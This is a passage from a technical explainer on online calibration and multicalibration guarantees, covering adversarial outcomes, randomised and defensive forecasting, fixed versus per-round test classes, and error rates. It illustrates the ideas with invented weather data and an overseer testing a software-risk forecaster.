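# Adaptive outcomes and adaptive tests in online calibration guarantees

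## What does an online calibration guarantee promise?

A probability forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as forecast, for every probability the forecaster uses. For example, it should rain on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Dawid gave the standard definition in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Calibration matters most to people who must act on forecasts they did not make. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) imagine a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar city and wonders whether to unpack an umbrella. The traveller can use the same rule, such as "umbrella above 70 percent", in any city where the forecasts are calibrated, without knowing how the forecasts are made.

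In online calibration, a forecaster makes predictions one at a time, each before its outcome is known. A forecasting procedure can guarantee calibration without any knowledge of what drives the outcomes. The guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent trying to make the forecaster fail. Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026) describe this in the usual way in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, saying that calibration is possible even where "outcomes can be chosen adaptively by an adversary".

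That wording is accurate, but it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose an AI system forecasts the probability that each proposed change to a company's software will break something. Its overseer reads that the forecaster is calibrated "even against an adversary", spends a week studying the log of past forecasts, and notices that the probabilities look low for late-night changes to the payment code. The overseer then writes a new test that takes only those changes and compares the average forecast with the share that broke something. The theorem may not guarantee that the forecaster will pass. It allows an adversary to choose the outcomes, but here the overseer has chosen the test, and the theorem covers that test only if it belongs to the class of tests for which the theorem bounds the error. Studying the log for a week is a good way to find tests outside that class.

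### One round of the game

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) breaks a round $t$ into four steps:

1. The forecaster sees a context $x_t$, such as the wind direction or the file that a software change touches.
2. The forecaster commits to a forecast distribution $\pi_t$, for example "say 0.4 with probability one third and 0.5 with probability two thirds".
3. The adversary picks the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day.
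4. The forecaster draws the realised forecast $p_t$ from $\pi_t$.

At step 3 the adversary may use everything that happened in earlier rounds, the current context and the forecast distribution, but not this round's draw. Papers differ on the order of the last two steps. Huang and colleagues have the forecaster draw first and keep the number private until the outcome is chosen, while Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, have the two sides move simultaneously. The order doesn't matter as long as the outcome cannot depend on the number drawn. After the round, both players see everything, and the adversary may use the draw in later rounds.

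No step in this list has anyone choosing a test. The tests sit outside the round, in the definition of error.

### Bias, calibration and groups

A test is a rule that gives each round a weight $h_t$, here 1 if the test picks the round and 0 if it does not. Over $T$ rounds, the bias on the test is

$$B(h)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\,(y_t-p_t).$$

A positive bias means that it rained more often than the forecasts implied on the rounds picked. (Some papers subtract the outcome from the forecast instead, which flips the sign and leaves the size alone.)

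Ordinary calibration uses one test for each forecast value $v$, namely the test that picks the rounds on which the forecaster said $v$. The calibration error adds up the sizes of those biases:

$$\mathrm{CalErr}(T)=\sum_{v}\Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}(y_t-v)\Big|.$$

Because the absolute value is taken separately for each forecast value, misses in opposite directions can cancel only if the forecaster gave the same number both times. For example, a surplus of rain on days forecast at 0.4 cannot make up for a shortage on days forecast at 0.8. A calibration guarantee means that the total error grows more slowly than $T$, so the error per round shrinks towards zero. How fast it can shrink is still an open problem, on which Dai and Fishelson have the latest explicit bound.

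On its own this is not much to ask. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey, give the example of weather that alternates forever between dry and wet. A forecaster who says 0.5 every day is calibrated on it, and so is one who calls every day correctly. The remedy is to ask for calibration on parts of the record as well as on the whole. A group test picks rounds by their context, through a function $g(x_t)$ that equals 1 inside the group and 0 outside. Multicalibration asks for a small error on every group in a class $G$ at once, and its error is the worst one in the class:

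$$\mathrm{MCErr}_G(T)=\max_{g\in G}\ \sum_{v}\Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v} g(x_t)\,(y_t-v)\Big|.$$

Ten days of invented weather show the two notions coming apart.

| Day | Wind | Forecast | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | east | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | west | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | east | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | west | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 | east | 0.8 | 1 |
| 6 | west | 0.4 | 1 |
| 7 | east | 0.8 | 0 |
| 8 | west | 0.8 | 1 |
| 9 | east | 0.4 | 0 |
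| 10 | west | 0.8 | 1 |

The forecaster said 0.4 on five days, and it rained on two of them. On the other five days the forecaster said 0.8, and it rained on four. Both frequencies equal the forecast probabilities, so the calibration error is zero.

Five of the days had an east wind. On three of them the forecast was 0.4 and all three were dry, which gives a bias of $0-3\times0.4=-1.2$. On the other two the forecast was 0.8 and one was wet, which gives $1-2\times0.8=-0.6$. The error on the east-wind group is therefore $1.2+0.6=1.8$. The forecasts on those five days average 0.56, but it rained on only one of them. The west-wind days have the same biases with the signs reversed, so the biases cancel in the total. If $G$ consists of "all days", "east wind" and "west wind", the multicalibration error is 1.8.

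Ten days are too few for any theorem to rule out this pattern. If it went on for years, a multicalibration guarantee for this $G$ would rule it out, but an ordinary calibration guarantee would not. Even a guarantee for "east wind" and "west wind" does not ensure calibration on smaller groups within them, such as east-wind days that follow a storm.

### Why the forecaster has to randomise

Without the forecast distribution in step 2, the guarantee is false. If the forecaster is deterministic, the past and the context fix today's forecast. An adversary who knows the procedure can then work out the forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent.

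If the forecast is below 0.5, it rains, and otherwise it stays dry. Forecasts below 0.5 are then too low by more than 0.5, and forecasts of 0.5 or above are too high by at least 0.5. Days that share a forecast miss in the same direction, so nothing cancels inside the absolute value signs, and after $T$ days the calibration error is at least $T/2$. The argument applies to any deterministic procedure, however it learns from past outcomes. The philosopher Gordon Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, points out that such a forecaster fails even a very crude standard with only two tests, one for days with forecasts below 0.5 and one for the rest.

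Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace this argument back at least to Hilary Putnam in 1963. Writers often credit it to Oakes (1985), whose one-page note *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* reaches the same conclusion with a less extreme rule. Under that rule, it rains with some probability $f(a)$ on days with forecast $a$, and $f(a)$ never equals $a$.

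Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that if the forecaster may randomise, some procedure brings the forecasts and the observed frequencies as close together as one likes, whatever the sequence of outcomes. In their later survey, they add that the outcomes may depend on earlier realised forecasts as well as on earlier outcomes. The adversary is adaptive in this sense.

A single round shows what the dice are for. Foster and Hart keep a running gap for each forecast value: the number of rainy days so far on which the forecaster used that value, minus the number the value implied. Say the gap at 0.4 is $+2$ (too much rain) and the gap at 0.5 is $-1$ (too little). Saying 0.4 again does harm if it rains, and saying 0.5 again does harm if it does not. So the forecaster says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3, in inverse proportion to the gaps. To keep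 score, multiply the gap at the forecast drawn by today's miss, $y_t-p_t$; a positive product means that today has made an old error worse. If it rains, the expected product is

$$\tfrac13\cdot 2\cdot 0.6+\tfrac23\cdot(-1)\cdot 0.5\approx 0.07,$$

and if it stays dry it is

$$\tfrac13\cdot 2\cdot(-0.4)+\tfrac23\cdot(-1)\cdot(-0.5)\approx 0.07.$$

The two are equal, so the adversary's choice of weather makes no difference, and a finer grid of forecasts shrinks the remainder further. The procedure only corrects for its own past errors and uses no insight into tomorrow's weather, so Foster and Hart suggest "backcasting" as a more accurate name than "forecasting".

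All of this depends on the adversary not seeing the draw. If the adversary sees it and applies the 50 percent rule, with rain after 0.4 and a dry day after 0.5, the expected product rises to $\tfrac13\cdot1.2+\tfrac23\cdot0.5\approx0.73$, eleven times as much. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the error per round may never shrink if the forecaster does not randomise or if the adversary sees the result. This restriction matters wherever people read a forecast before they act and their actions affect the outcome, as when a programmer sees "5 percent risk" and skips the review. Perdomo and Recht (2025) explain in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that deterministic forecasts can pass tests whose weights vary continuously with the forecast, even when the adversary knows the forecast. This guarantee does not cover tests with a sharp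 edge, such as "all days below 0.5".

### A test is a function

"East wind" is a function of the context, but a test can also depend on past outcomes. In their survey, Foster and Vohra consider weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet, with a forecast of 0.5 every day. The forecasts match the frequency of rain over all days, over odd days and over even days, but they fail on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. A test can also depend on the current forecast, as in "even days on which the forecast is below 0.5". The group functions in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* have the form $g(x,v)$, where $x$ is the context and $v$ is the forecast value.

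A test of this kind is not adaptive, though it can look adaptive because the days it picks depend on the weather. Nobody can say in January which days in June will follow two dry ones, but the function that picks them is the same in June as it was in January. A forecaster who knows the function in January can guard against it, whichever days it picks.

*Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) extends multicalibration to outcomes with more than two values, and its main bound holds "against every adaptive adversary". The paper first fixes a finite family of groups, which the forecaster knows and can evaluate on any context. For every such family, there is a forecaster that, against every adversary, has a small error on every group in the family. The bound does not guarantee that a forecaster built for one family will have a small error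 on a group outside it.

Tests can differ independently in who chooses them, when they are chosen, and what the forecaster sees of them before forecasting. In Vovk and Shafer's game, for example, a player called Sceptic does the testing, and a separate player, Reality, sets the outcomes. Sceptic may pick a new function in every round, based on everything that has happened so far, but must show it to the forecaster before the forecaster moves. This differs from a family of groups fixed in advance in both who chooses the test and when, but the forecaster still sees the test before forecasting.

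The overseer chose the payment-code test after a week with the forecasts, which answers the first two questions. The answer to the third depends on how the overseer uses the test. If the overseer runs it on the old log, it is an after-the-fact test, because the forecaster made those forecasts without seeing it. If the overseer instead gives the same code to the forecaster before next month's changes come in, it is an announced test, and the forecaster can prepare for it.

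## Which moves may an adversary adapt in the standard theorems?

In the standard theorems, the adversary may adapt the contexts and outcomes to everything that has happened so far, but the class of tests $G$ stays fixed. In all the upper bounds, as in Huang and colleagues' bound for several outcomes, $G$ is chosen first, then a forecaster built for it, then the adversary.

### What each theorem allows

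Much of the recent work builds on *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021). Huang and colleagues credit that paper with the first efficient algorithm for online multicalibration whose error grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Its adversary maps past contexts, forecasts and outcomes to a probability distribution over the next context and outcome. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (Lee, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) derives nearly the same bound from a more general game, in which the adversary sees the forecast distribution before setting the probability of the outcome. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) extends the approach from averages to other summaries of an uncertain outcome, such as its median. *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online $\ell_1$-Multicalibration* (Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla, 2025) lowers the total error over all forecast values.

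| Theorem | What the adversary adapts | What it sees of the current forecast | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Online Multivalid Learning* | context and outcome | nothing | a finite collection of groups of contexts |
| Lee and colleagues | context and outcome | the forecast distribution | a collection of groups, known to the forecaster at the start |
| Noarov and Roth | context and outcome, within a smoothness limit | nothing | a finite collection of groups |
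| Ghuge and colleagues | context and outcome | nothing | a class of bounded functions of the context |
| *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* | nothing | nothing | three functions of context and forecast, or a longer list of functions of the context alone |
| Huang and colleagues (May 2026) | context and outcome | the forecast distribution | a finite family of groups |
| Huang and colleagues (October 2026) | context and outcome, with more than two possible outcomes | the forecast distribution | a finite family of groups, known to the forecaster |

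In theorems where the adversary sees nothing of the current forecast, it moves before the forecaster. This weakens the adversary only slightly, because an adversary who knows the forecaster's procedure and the record of past rounds can work out the forecast distribution for any context it might show. In all of these theorems, the adversary chooses the outcome without seeing the number drawn from that distribution.

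Two of the papers put further limits on the adversary. Noarov and Roth assume that, on average over the rounds, a small change in the forecast changes its expected error only slightly. This always holds for a probability of rain, because moving the forecast by 0.01 moves the expected error by 0.01. For a median, it can fail if the adversary concentrates outcomes at a single point. Ghuge and colleagues' second algorithm avoids going through the groups one by one to save time, but its guarantee restricts the contexts, which the other theorems let the adversary adapt. Either the forecaster must know in advance which contexts may come up, or the contexts must satisfy a separation condition.

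### One forecaster for a whole list of tests

The algorithm in *Online Multivalid Learning* shows what the list of tests does. Divide the forecasts from 0 to 1 into $n$ equal ranges, or buckets. For each group $g$ and each bucket $i$, the forecaster keeps a running bias, which after $s$ rounds is

$$V_s^{g,i}=\sum_{t\le s:\ p_t\in\text{bucket }i} g(x_t)\,(y_t-p_t).$$

The aim is to keep all of these numbers close to zero at once. To do so, the forecaster rolls them into a single number, the potential:

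$$L_s=\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(e^{\eta V_s^{g,i}}+e^{-\eta V_s^{g,i}}\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive number that we choose at the end. Every bias $V$, positive or negative, satisfies $e^{\eta|V|}\le L$, so if the potential $L$ is small, every bias is small too.

Now take one round with context $x$, and suppose the forecast $p$ falls in bucket $i$. The only biases that change are those for bucket $i$ and the groups that contain $x$, and each changes by $y-p$. The inequality $e^z\le 1+z+2z^2$, which holds for $|z|\le\frac12$, then shows that the potential rises by at most

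$$\eta\,(y-p)\,C_i(x)+2\eta^2L,\qquad\text{where}\quad C_i(x)=\sum_{g\ni x}\Big(e^{\eta V^{g,i}}-e^{-\eta V^{g,i}}\Big).$$

$C_i(x)$ summarizes the past forecast errors in bucket $i$ on the groups that today's context belongs to. It is positive if, on balance, rain followed forecasts in that bucket more often than predicted, and negative if rain followed less often.

Could the forecaster keep the first term small without knowing $y$? A minimax argument shows that it can. If the adversary had to announce the chance of rain first, the forecaster would simply repeat it, and the first term would vanish up to rounding. The expected value of that term is linear in the chance of rain and in the forecaster's probabilities, so by the minimax theorem the forecaster can do as well when it moves first. The distribution that achieves this is easy to write down:

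- If every $C_i(x)$ is positive, forecast 1. Then $y-p$ is zero or negative, and the first term cannot be positive.
- If every $C_i(x)$ is negative, forecast 0, for the same reason.
- Otherwise, some pair of neighbouring buckets $i$ and $i+1$ have values of opposite sign, or one of them is zero. Choose a probability $q$ with $q\,C_i+(1-q)\,C_{i+1}=0$. Forecast $\frac in-\varepsilon$ with probability $q$ and $\frac in$ otherwise, where $\varepsilon$ is as small as one likes.

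In the last case, the expected value of $(y-p)\,C$ is

$$q\Big(y-\tfrac in+\varepsilon\Big)C_i+(1-q)\Big(y-\tfrac in\Big)C_{i+1}=\varepsilon\,q\,C_i .$$

The outcome $y$ no longer appears, so it doesn't matter whether the adversary knows $q$. Foster and Hart's randomisation between 0.4 and 0.5 works the same way, with a single gap for each forecast value. Here $C_i(x)$ replaces that gap and pools many groups.

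The ten days of invented weather show why the list matters. There are two buckets, one for forecasts below 0.5 and one for the rest, and the list contains "all days", "east wind" and "west wind". The biases for all days are zero, and those for the east wind are $-1.2$ and $-0.6$. If day 11 brings an east wind, both values of $C$ are therefore negative, and the algorithm forecasts 0. If it brings a west wind, the algorithm forecasts 1. If the list contains only "all days", both values of $C$ are zero in any wind, and the algorithm forecasts just under 0.5. The east-wind bias is still in the record, but it doesn't affect the forecast because no term in the potential contains it.

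What remains is to add up the rounds. The potential starts at $2|G|n$, because every bias is zero and every exponential equals 1. In each round its expected value grows by a factor of at most $1+\eta\varepsilon+2\eta^2$. After $T$ rounds it is at most $2|G|n\,e^{T(\eta\varepsilon+2\eta^2)}$ in expectation. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

$$\frac1T\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{g,i}|V_T^{g,i}|\Big]\le\frac{\ln(2|G|n)}{\eta T}+\varepsilon+2\eta .$$

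A small $\eta$ makes the first term large, and a large $\eta$ makes the last term large. The best compromise is $\eta=\sqrt{\ln(2|G|n)/(2T)}$, and the bound becomes

$$\varepsilon+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|G|n)}{T}} .$$

The number of tests affects the error only through the starting value of the potential. Since the proof takes the logarithm of the potential, a long list of tests adds little to the error. It can still make the algorithm much slower, because every round requires a sum over all the groups that contain the current context, which in the worst case is the whole list. For some classes, such as groups that combine yes-or-no features, a program can find the relevant groups without searching through the rest.

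### What the bound is worth after 10,000 rounds

With 10,000 rounds, 20 buckets and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the formula gives these values:

| Number of tests | Largest bias, divided by the number of rounds | Rounds needed to bring this down to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.081 | about 664,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.102 | about 1,032,000 |

Using a hundred times as many tests raises the bound by a quarter, or requires a little over one and a half times as many rounds to keep the bound the same. Lee and colleagues' more general argument has a larger constant and gives 0.115 for 100 tests. All of these numbers bound an average over the forecaster's draws. A second formula in *Online Multivalid Learning* gives a bound of 0.19 that holds with 95 percent probability.

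The tests add little to the bound, but it is still weak for this number of rounds. A value of 0.081 allows a total bias of about 815 on any one combination of group and bucket. If a combination contains 5,000 rounds, the average forecast and the frequency of rain can differ by up to 0.16. If it contains 500 rounds, which is what each bucket gets when the forecasts are evenly spread, the theorem allows a gap of 1.6. This guarantees nothing, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The paper recommends an error far below $1/n$, which is 0.05 here.

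Even when a guarantee covers a test, it is weaker if the test picks few rounds, and it can be empty. Suppose the overseer's late-night payment-code test had been on the list from the start and picked 1 percent of 10,000 software changes. The total bias on those 100 changes could never reach the bound of 815, so the theorem would not constrain it.

### How large can the class be?

The list of tests can grow a hundredfold with little loss, and *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) shows that it can even be countably infinite. Lehrer's tests pick rounds and events based on past outcomes, and his forecaster knows the list. On every sequence of outcomes, the forecaster passes every test on the list in the long run. The list can include every test that a computer program could carry out, although no program can then compute the forecasts.

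Lehrer gets this from a result about an inspector who draws a test at random. If the forecaster knows the distribution, some forecasting scheme passes the drawn test with probability one, so randomizing does not help the inspector. The distribution can give every test on a countable list a positive probability, and then a forecaster who passes with probability one cannot fail any of them.

These tests compare average forecasts with frequencies without grouping the rounds by the current forecast. *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (2003), by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, adds that grouping. Its forecaster matches the frequencies on any countable collection of subsequences, separately within each of countably many forecast ranges.

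Both results hold in the limit and give no rate of convergence. A small change to the potential shows why no single rate can cover an infinite list of tests. Suppose test number $k$ has a positive weight $a_k$, with the weights summing to 1, and its terms in the potential are multiplied by $a_k$. The potential then starts at $2n$ instead of infinity, and the proof goes through with $\ln(2n/a_k)$ in place of $\ln(2|G|n)$ in the first term of the bound. Tests early in the list get a good bound soon, but because the weights tend to zero, at any given time the bound is still weak for tests far enough down the list.

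For uncountable classes, the guarantee can fail even if every test is simple. Let the context be the temperature, as an exact real number, and let the class contain the tests "warmer than $c$" and "colder than $c$" for every $c$. The adversary tosses a coin each day to decide whether it rains. After a wet day it keeps all later temperatures below that day's, and after a dry day it keeps them above. It can always do this because there is another real number between any two. After $T$ days, some $c$ has all the wet days above it and all the dry days below. The forecaster could not predict the coin, so the sizes of its errors add up to about $T/2$. Its errors on wet days are all underestimates and its errors on dry days are all overestimates, so they don't cancel within either group, and one of the two tests at $c$ has a bias of at least about $T/4$.

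This adversary adapts the contexts as well as the outcomes, and it needs unlimited precision. With $N$ possible readings, its strategy works for about $\log_2 N$ rounds, the same logarithm as in the error bound. If the thermometer reads in tenths of a degree from $-20$ to $40$, there are about 600 readings, so the strategy works for about nine days.

In *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules*, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2011) bound the error for infinite classes of tests using complexity measures such as the Littlestone dimension, which counts how many rounds an adversary can keep up a search of this kind. For a finite list of $K$ tests, they reach an error per round of order $\sqrt{\log K/T}$. Their argument proves that a suitable forecaster exists but does not construct one, as *Online Multivalid Learning* points out.

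Ghuge and colleagues do construct one for classes whose members are close to one another. They look for a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within $\beta$ of one of them at every context. Changing a test by at most $\beta$ changes the error per round by at most $\beta$, so the forecaster can run on the finite set with little loss. This works for linear functions of a context with $d$ coordinates, for example, but the running time grows like $(\sqrt T)^d$, which is $10^{20}$ for ten coordinates and 10,000 rounds. The method also doesn't help with sharp groups, whose weights are 0 and 1, because any two different groups differ by 1 at some context and so can't approximate each other.

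*Online Multivalid Learning* can handle an infinite family of sharp groups if every context belongs to only a few of them. It replaces the total number of groups in the logarithm with the largest number of groups that any one context belongs to. This does not cover the temperature tests, because every temperature lies in infinitely many of them.

### The current rates

The bounds above concern the worst combination of group and bucket. The multicalibration error defined in the previous section adds up the biases over all forecast values, so it is harder to keep small. If each of $n$ buckets has a bias of order $\sqrt T$, the sum is of order $n\sqrt T$, and rounding the forecasts to $n$ values adds up to another $T/n$. With the best choice of $n$, the total is of order $T^{3/4}$. Ghuge and colleagues reduce this to about $T^{2/3}$, a rate that also follows from a result of Noarov and colleagues.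 For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the total from about 32,000 to 10,000.

In 2026, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proved that no forecaster can do better than order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case, which settled the best rate for multicalibration up to logarithmic factors. Multicalibration is strictly harder than ordinary calibration, because the best rate without groups, though not known exactly, lies between about $T^{0.544}$ and a rate very slightly below $T^{2/3}$.

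In the proof, the contexts cycle repeatedly through about $T^{1/3}$ evenly spaced values between 0.25 and 0.75, and the chance of rain equals the context. An honest forecaster only has to repeat the context it sees, but chance still makes the frequencies of rain differ from the forecasts. With a million rounds and 100 contexts, each context comes up 10,000 times, and its number of rainy days typically differs from the expected value by about 38. Over all the contexts, these errors add up to about 3,800.

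A forecaster might try to reduce the error by shading some forecasts, so that surpluses and shortages of rain fall on the same forecast value and cancel. To stop this, the proof groups rounds by whether the forecast is well above the context, well below it, or close to it. Deliberately high forecasts build up a bias in the first group, and deliberately low ones do so in the second. A forecaster that stays close to the context still incurs the error due to noise.

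These groups have to depend on the forecast. If a fixed number of groups depend only on the context, a forecaster can run a separate calibrated procedure for each combination of memberships (eight for three groups) and do as well as in ordinary calibration, up to a constant. If membership depends on the forecast, the forecaster does not know which procedure to use until after it has forecast. For groups that depend only on the context, the paper proves the same lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, using a number of groups that grows like $\log^3T$.

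In both constructions, the adversary adapts nothing. The outcomes and groups are independent of what the forecaster does, and the tests are fixed functions even where they take the forecast as an input. So the $T^{2/3}$ comes from having to pass demanding tests, and the forecaster can't avoid it even if it knows the tests and the chance of rain in every round.

Other sequences of outcomes are easier, and two of the papers in the table take advantage of this. "Instance-adaptive" in their titles refers to the size of the error. The forecaster in Huang and colleagues' May 2026 paper starts with a coarse grid of forecast values and splits an interval only after using it often. If there are no groups and the chance of rain changes at most $J-1$ times, the error is about $\sqrt{JT}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and three changes, $\sqrt{JT}$ is 2,000, compared with 10,000 for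 the worst-case rate.

The October paper does something similar for forecasts with many possible outcomes. With ten outcomes, the worst-case error is of order $T^{10/11}$, which is hardly better than no guarantee. If the true probabilities all lie on a line within the space of possible forecasts, Huang and colleagues reduce the exponent to $2/3$, even if the forecaster doesn't know the line. Their result also covers probabilities that lie only near a low-dimensional set, which they note can be chosen "after play". This set only describes how simple the outcomes turned out to be. The test is not chosen late, because the bound holds on the groups the forecaster had from the beginning.

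### If the adversary sees the forecast first

All the upper bounds so far require the draw to stay hidden until the adversary has chosen the outcome. The algorithm for a list of tests and Foster and Hart's procedure both need this because $C_i$ and $C_{i+1}$ cancel only on average over the draw.

Foster and Hart deal with leaked forecasts in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018). Their solution is to weaken the tests. A sharp test can treat forecasts of 0.499 and 0.5 as if they had nothing to do with each other. A smooth test gives each forecast a weight $w(p)$ that changes no faster than the forecast itself:

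$$|w(p)-w(p')|\le|p-p'| .$$

Smooth calibration, as now commonly defined, requires a small bias on every test of this kind. The forecaster can pass these tests without randomising, as with the continuous tests of Perdomo and Recht, so there is no random draw that could leak to the adversary.

The algorithm above explains why. Take a finite list of smooth tests $w_1,\dots,w_K$ with running biases $V_1,\dots,V_K$. (A long enough list comes close to every smooth test.) In place of one number $C_i$ for each bucket, there is now a function of the forecast:

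$$C(p)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(p)\,\big(e^{\eta V_k}-e^{-\eta V_k}\big).$$

Each weight is continuous, so $C$ is continuous too. If $C$ is positive everywhere, the forecaster predicts 1, and if it is negative everywhere, the forecaster predicts 0. Otherwise $C$ is zero at some $p$, and the forecaster predicts that $p$. Then $(y-p)\,C(p)$ is zero whatever the outcome $y$, so the adversary gains nothing from knowing $p$. With sharp buckets, $C$ can jump from positive to negative at the edge of a bucket without equalling zero, so the earlier algorithm has to randomise between the two sides.

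The drawback is that the guarantee no longer covers some tests that matter in practice. Suppose the forecaster alternates between 0.49 and 0.50, and the adversary, who sees each forecast, makes it rain after 0.49 and keeps it dry after 0.50. The ordinary calibration error is 0.505 per day, which is close to the maximum for forecasts this near 0.5. A smooth test must give the two forecasts almost the same weight, so the errors nearly cancel. The bias it measures is at most 0.0075 per day, which makes the forecaster good by the smooth standard. But someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is at least 0.5 will carry it on every dry day and never when it rains.

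## Can the tests change from round to round?

The tests can change from round to round, as long as the forecaster sees each round's test before it forecasts. The theorems in the previous section fix the class of tests at the start, but not every online guarantee requires this. A tester can create a new test each round, using earlier results and anything else learned since the last round, and the forecaster can still keep the bias small.

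### A new bet every round

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, treat testing as gambling. The forecast $p$ is the price of a ticket that pays $y$, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The tester, called Sceptic, buys $s$ tickets (a negative $s$ means selling) and gains $s(y-p)$. Sceptic makes money by buying when the forecasts are too low and by selling when they are too high.

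Sceptic's winnings are a general measure of disagreement between forecasts and outcomes. Suppose Sceptic starts with 1 and never risks going into debt. If the outcomes follow the forecast probabilities, the chance that Sceptic's capital ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Conversely, Jean Ville proved that for any statistical test that would reject the true probabilities less than 5 percent of the time, some such betting strategy ends up with more than 20 whenever the test rejects. A result about bets therefore applies to many statistical tests besides tests of calibration.

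Each round of the game has four steps:

1. Reality shows the context $x_t$.
2. Sceptic announces a continuous function $S_t$, where $S_t(p)$ is the number of tickets Sceptic will buy if the forecast is $p$.
3. The forecaster announces $p_t$.
4. Reality announces the outcome $y_t$, and Sceptic's capital changes by $S_t(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$.

Sceptic announces a function of the forecast, not a number, so the bet can depend on a forecast that hasn't been made yet. Sceptic can also choose a new function each round, whatever the earlier ones were. Vovk and Shafer considered making Sceptic announce a strategy for the whole game at the start, but decided against it because the players may receive information from outside the game, some of it unanticipated. For example, an overseer who reads a bug report on Tuesday can use it in Wednesday's test.

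The forecaster can make sure that Sceptic's capital never rises, whatever Sceptic and Reality do. The proof has three cases:

- If $S_t(p)=0$ for some $p$, forecast that $p$. Sceptic then buys no tickets and gains nothing.
- If $S_t(p)>0$ for every $p$, forecast 1. Sceptic buys tickets at a price of 1 that pay at most 1, so the gain $S_t(1)(y_t-1)$ is zero or negative.
- If $S_t(p)<0$ for every $p$, forecast 0. Sceptic gives away tickets that may pay 1, so the gain $S_t(0)\,y_t$ is zero or negative.

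There is no fourth case, because a continuous function cannot go from positive to negative without being zero somewhere. This completes the proof.

For example, suppose Sceptic announces $S(p)=2-5p$ on Monday, and so buys below 0.4 and sells above it. The forecaster says 0.4, and Sceptic gains nothing whether or not it rains. On Tuesday Sceptic switches to $S(p)=1+p$, and so buys at every price. The forecaster says 1, and Sceptic breaks even if it rains and loses 2 if it stays dry.

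The forecaster in the previous section used the same three cases to handle a fixed list of smooth tests, also without randomising. But the proof proceeds one round at a time, so it does not require the list to stay fixed.

In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk traces the idea, which predates the game, to a 1976 result by Leonid Levin on tests of randomness, and credits Takemura with the first version for repeated forecasts. Vovk also notes that the result holds even if Sceptic discloses the strategy "in a piecemeal manner". In *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues extend the theorem to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes, using a fixed-point theorem instead of the three cases.

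### From Sceptic's capital to the bias on a test

To bound bias, Vovk and colleagues divide Sceptic's money into accounts, one for each test. The same method works with one account for each tester, who may change tests every round.

Suppose there are $K$ testers. In round $t$, tester $k$ announces a weight $w_{k,t}(p)$ between 0 and 1 that varies continuously with the forecast $p$. The weight needs to be continuous only in the forecast. A test such as "changes to the payment code" can give weight 1 to rounds with such a change and 0 to all others, because within a round its weight is the same for every forecast, and a constant function is continuous.

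Give each tester two accounts, one that bets on the forecasts being too low and one that bets on their being too high. All $2K$ accounts start with $1/(2K)$. In each round an account stakes a fraction $\varepsilon\le\frac12$ of its money, multiplied by the tester's weight. After $T$ rounds, tester $k$'s "too low" account contains

$$\frac{1}{2K}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1+\varepsilon\,w_{k,t}(p_t)(y_t-p_t)\big).$$

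The sum of all the bets is a continuous function of the forecast, so the forecaster can keep the total capital from ever exceeding 1. No account can go below zero, so no single account can exceed 1 either, and the product is at most $2K$. Now take logarithms and use $\ln(1+z)\ge z-z^2$, which holds for $|z|\le\frac12$. If $B_k$ is the bias on the rounds that tester $k$ picked and $N_k$ is their total weight, then

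$$B_k\le\frac{\ln(2K)}{\varepsilon}+\varepsilon N_k .$$

The "too high" account gives the same bound for $-B_k$. If no tester picks more than $N$ rounds, the choice $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(2K)/N}$ gives

$$|B_k|\le 2\sqrt{N\ln(2K)} .$$

With five testers and 10,000 rounds, the bias for each tester is at most 303, or 0.03 per round, however often the testers change their tests. A single tester who picks 400 rounds can find a bias of at most 33, or a gap of about 8 percentage points between the average forecast and the observed frequency. The forecaster must set $\varepsilon$ in advance to suit the number of picks, but it can hedge by running accounts with several values of $\varepsilon$ at once.

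The forecasts depend heavily on the tests. If no weight depends on the forecast, Sceptic's function is constant in $p$, and the forecaster can say 0 or 1 every day. Vovk and colleagues show that, with the single test "all days", such forecasts keep the total bias at or below 1 forever. They get more natural forecasts from bell-shaped tests, each of which gives most weight to forecasts near one value. On 1,000 simulated coin tosses, these forecasts nearly matched those of Laplace's rule, which stays close to the running frequency. The researchers then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros and climbed again during the ones, with a pause around 0.5.

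### Bets with a sharp edge

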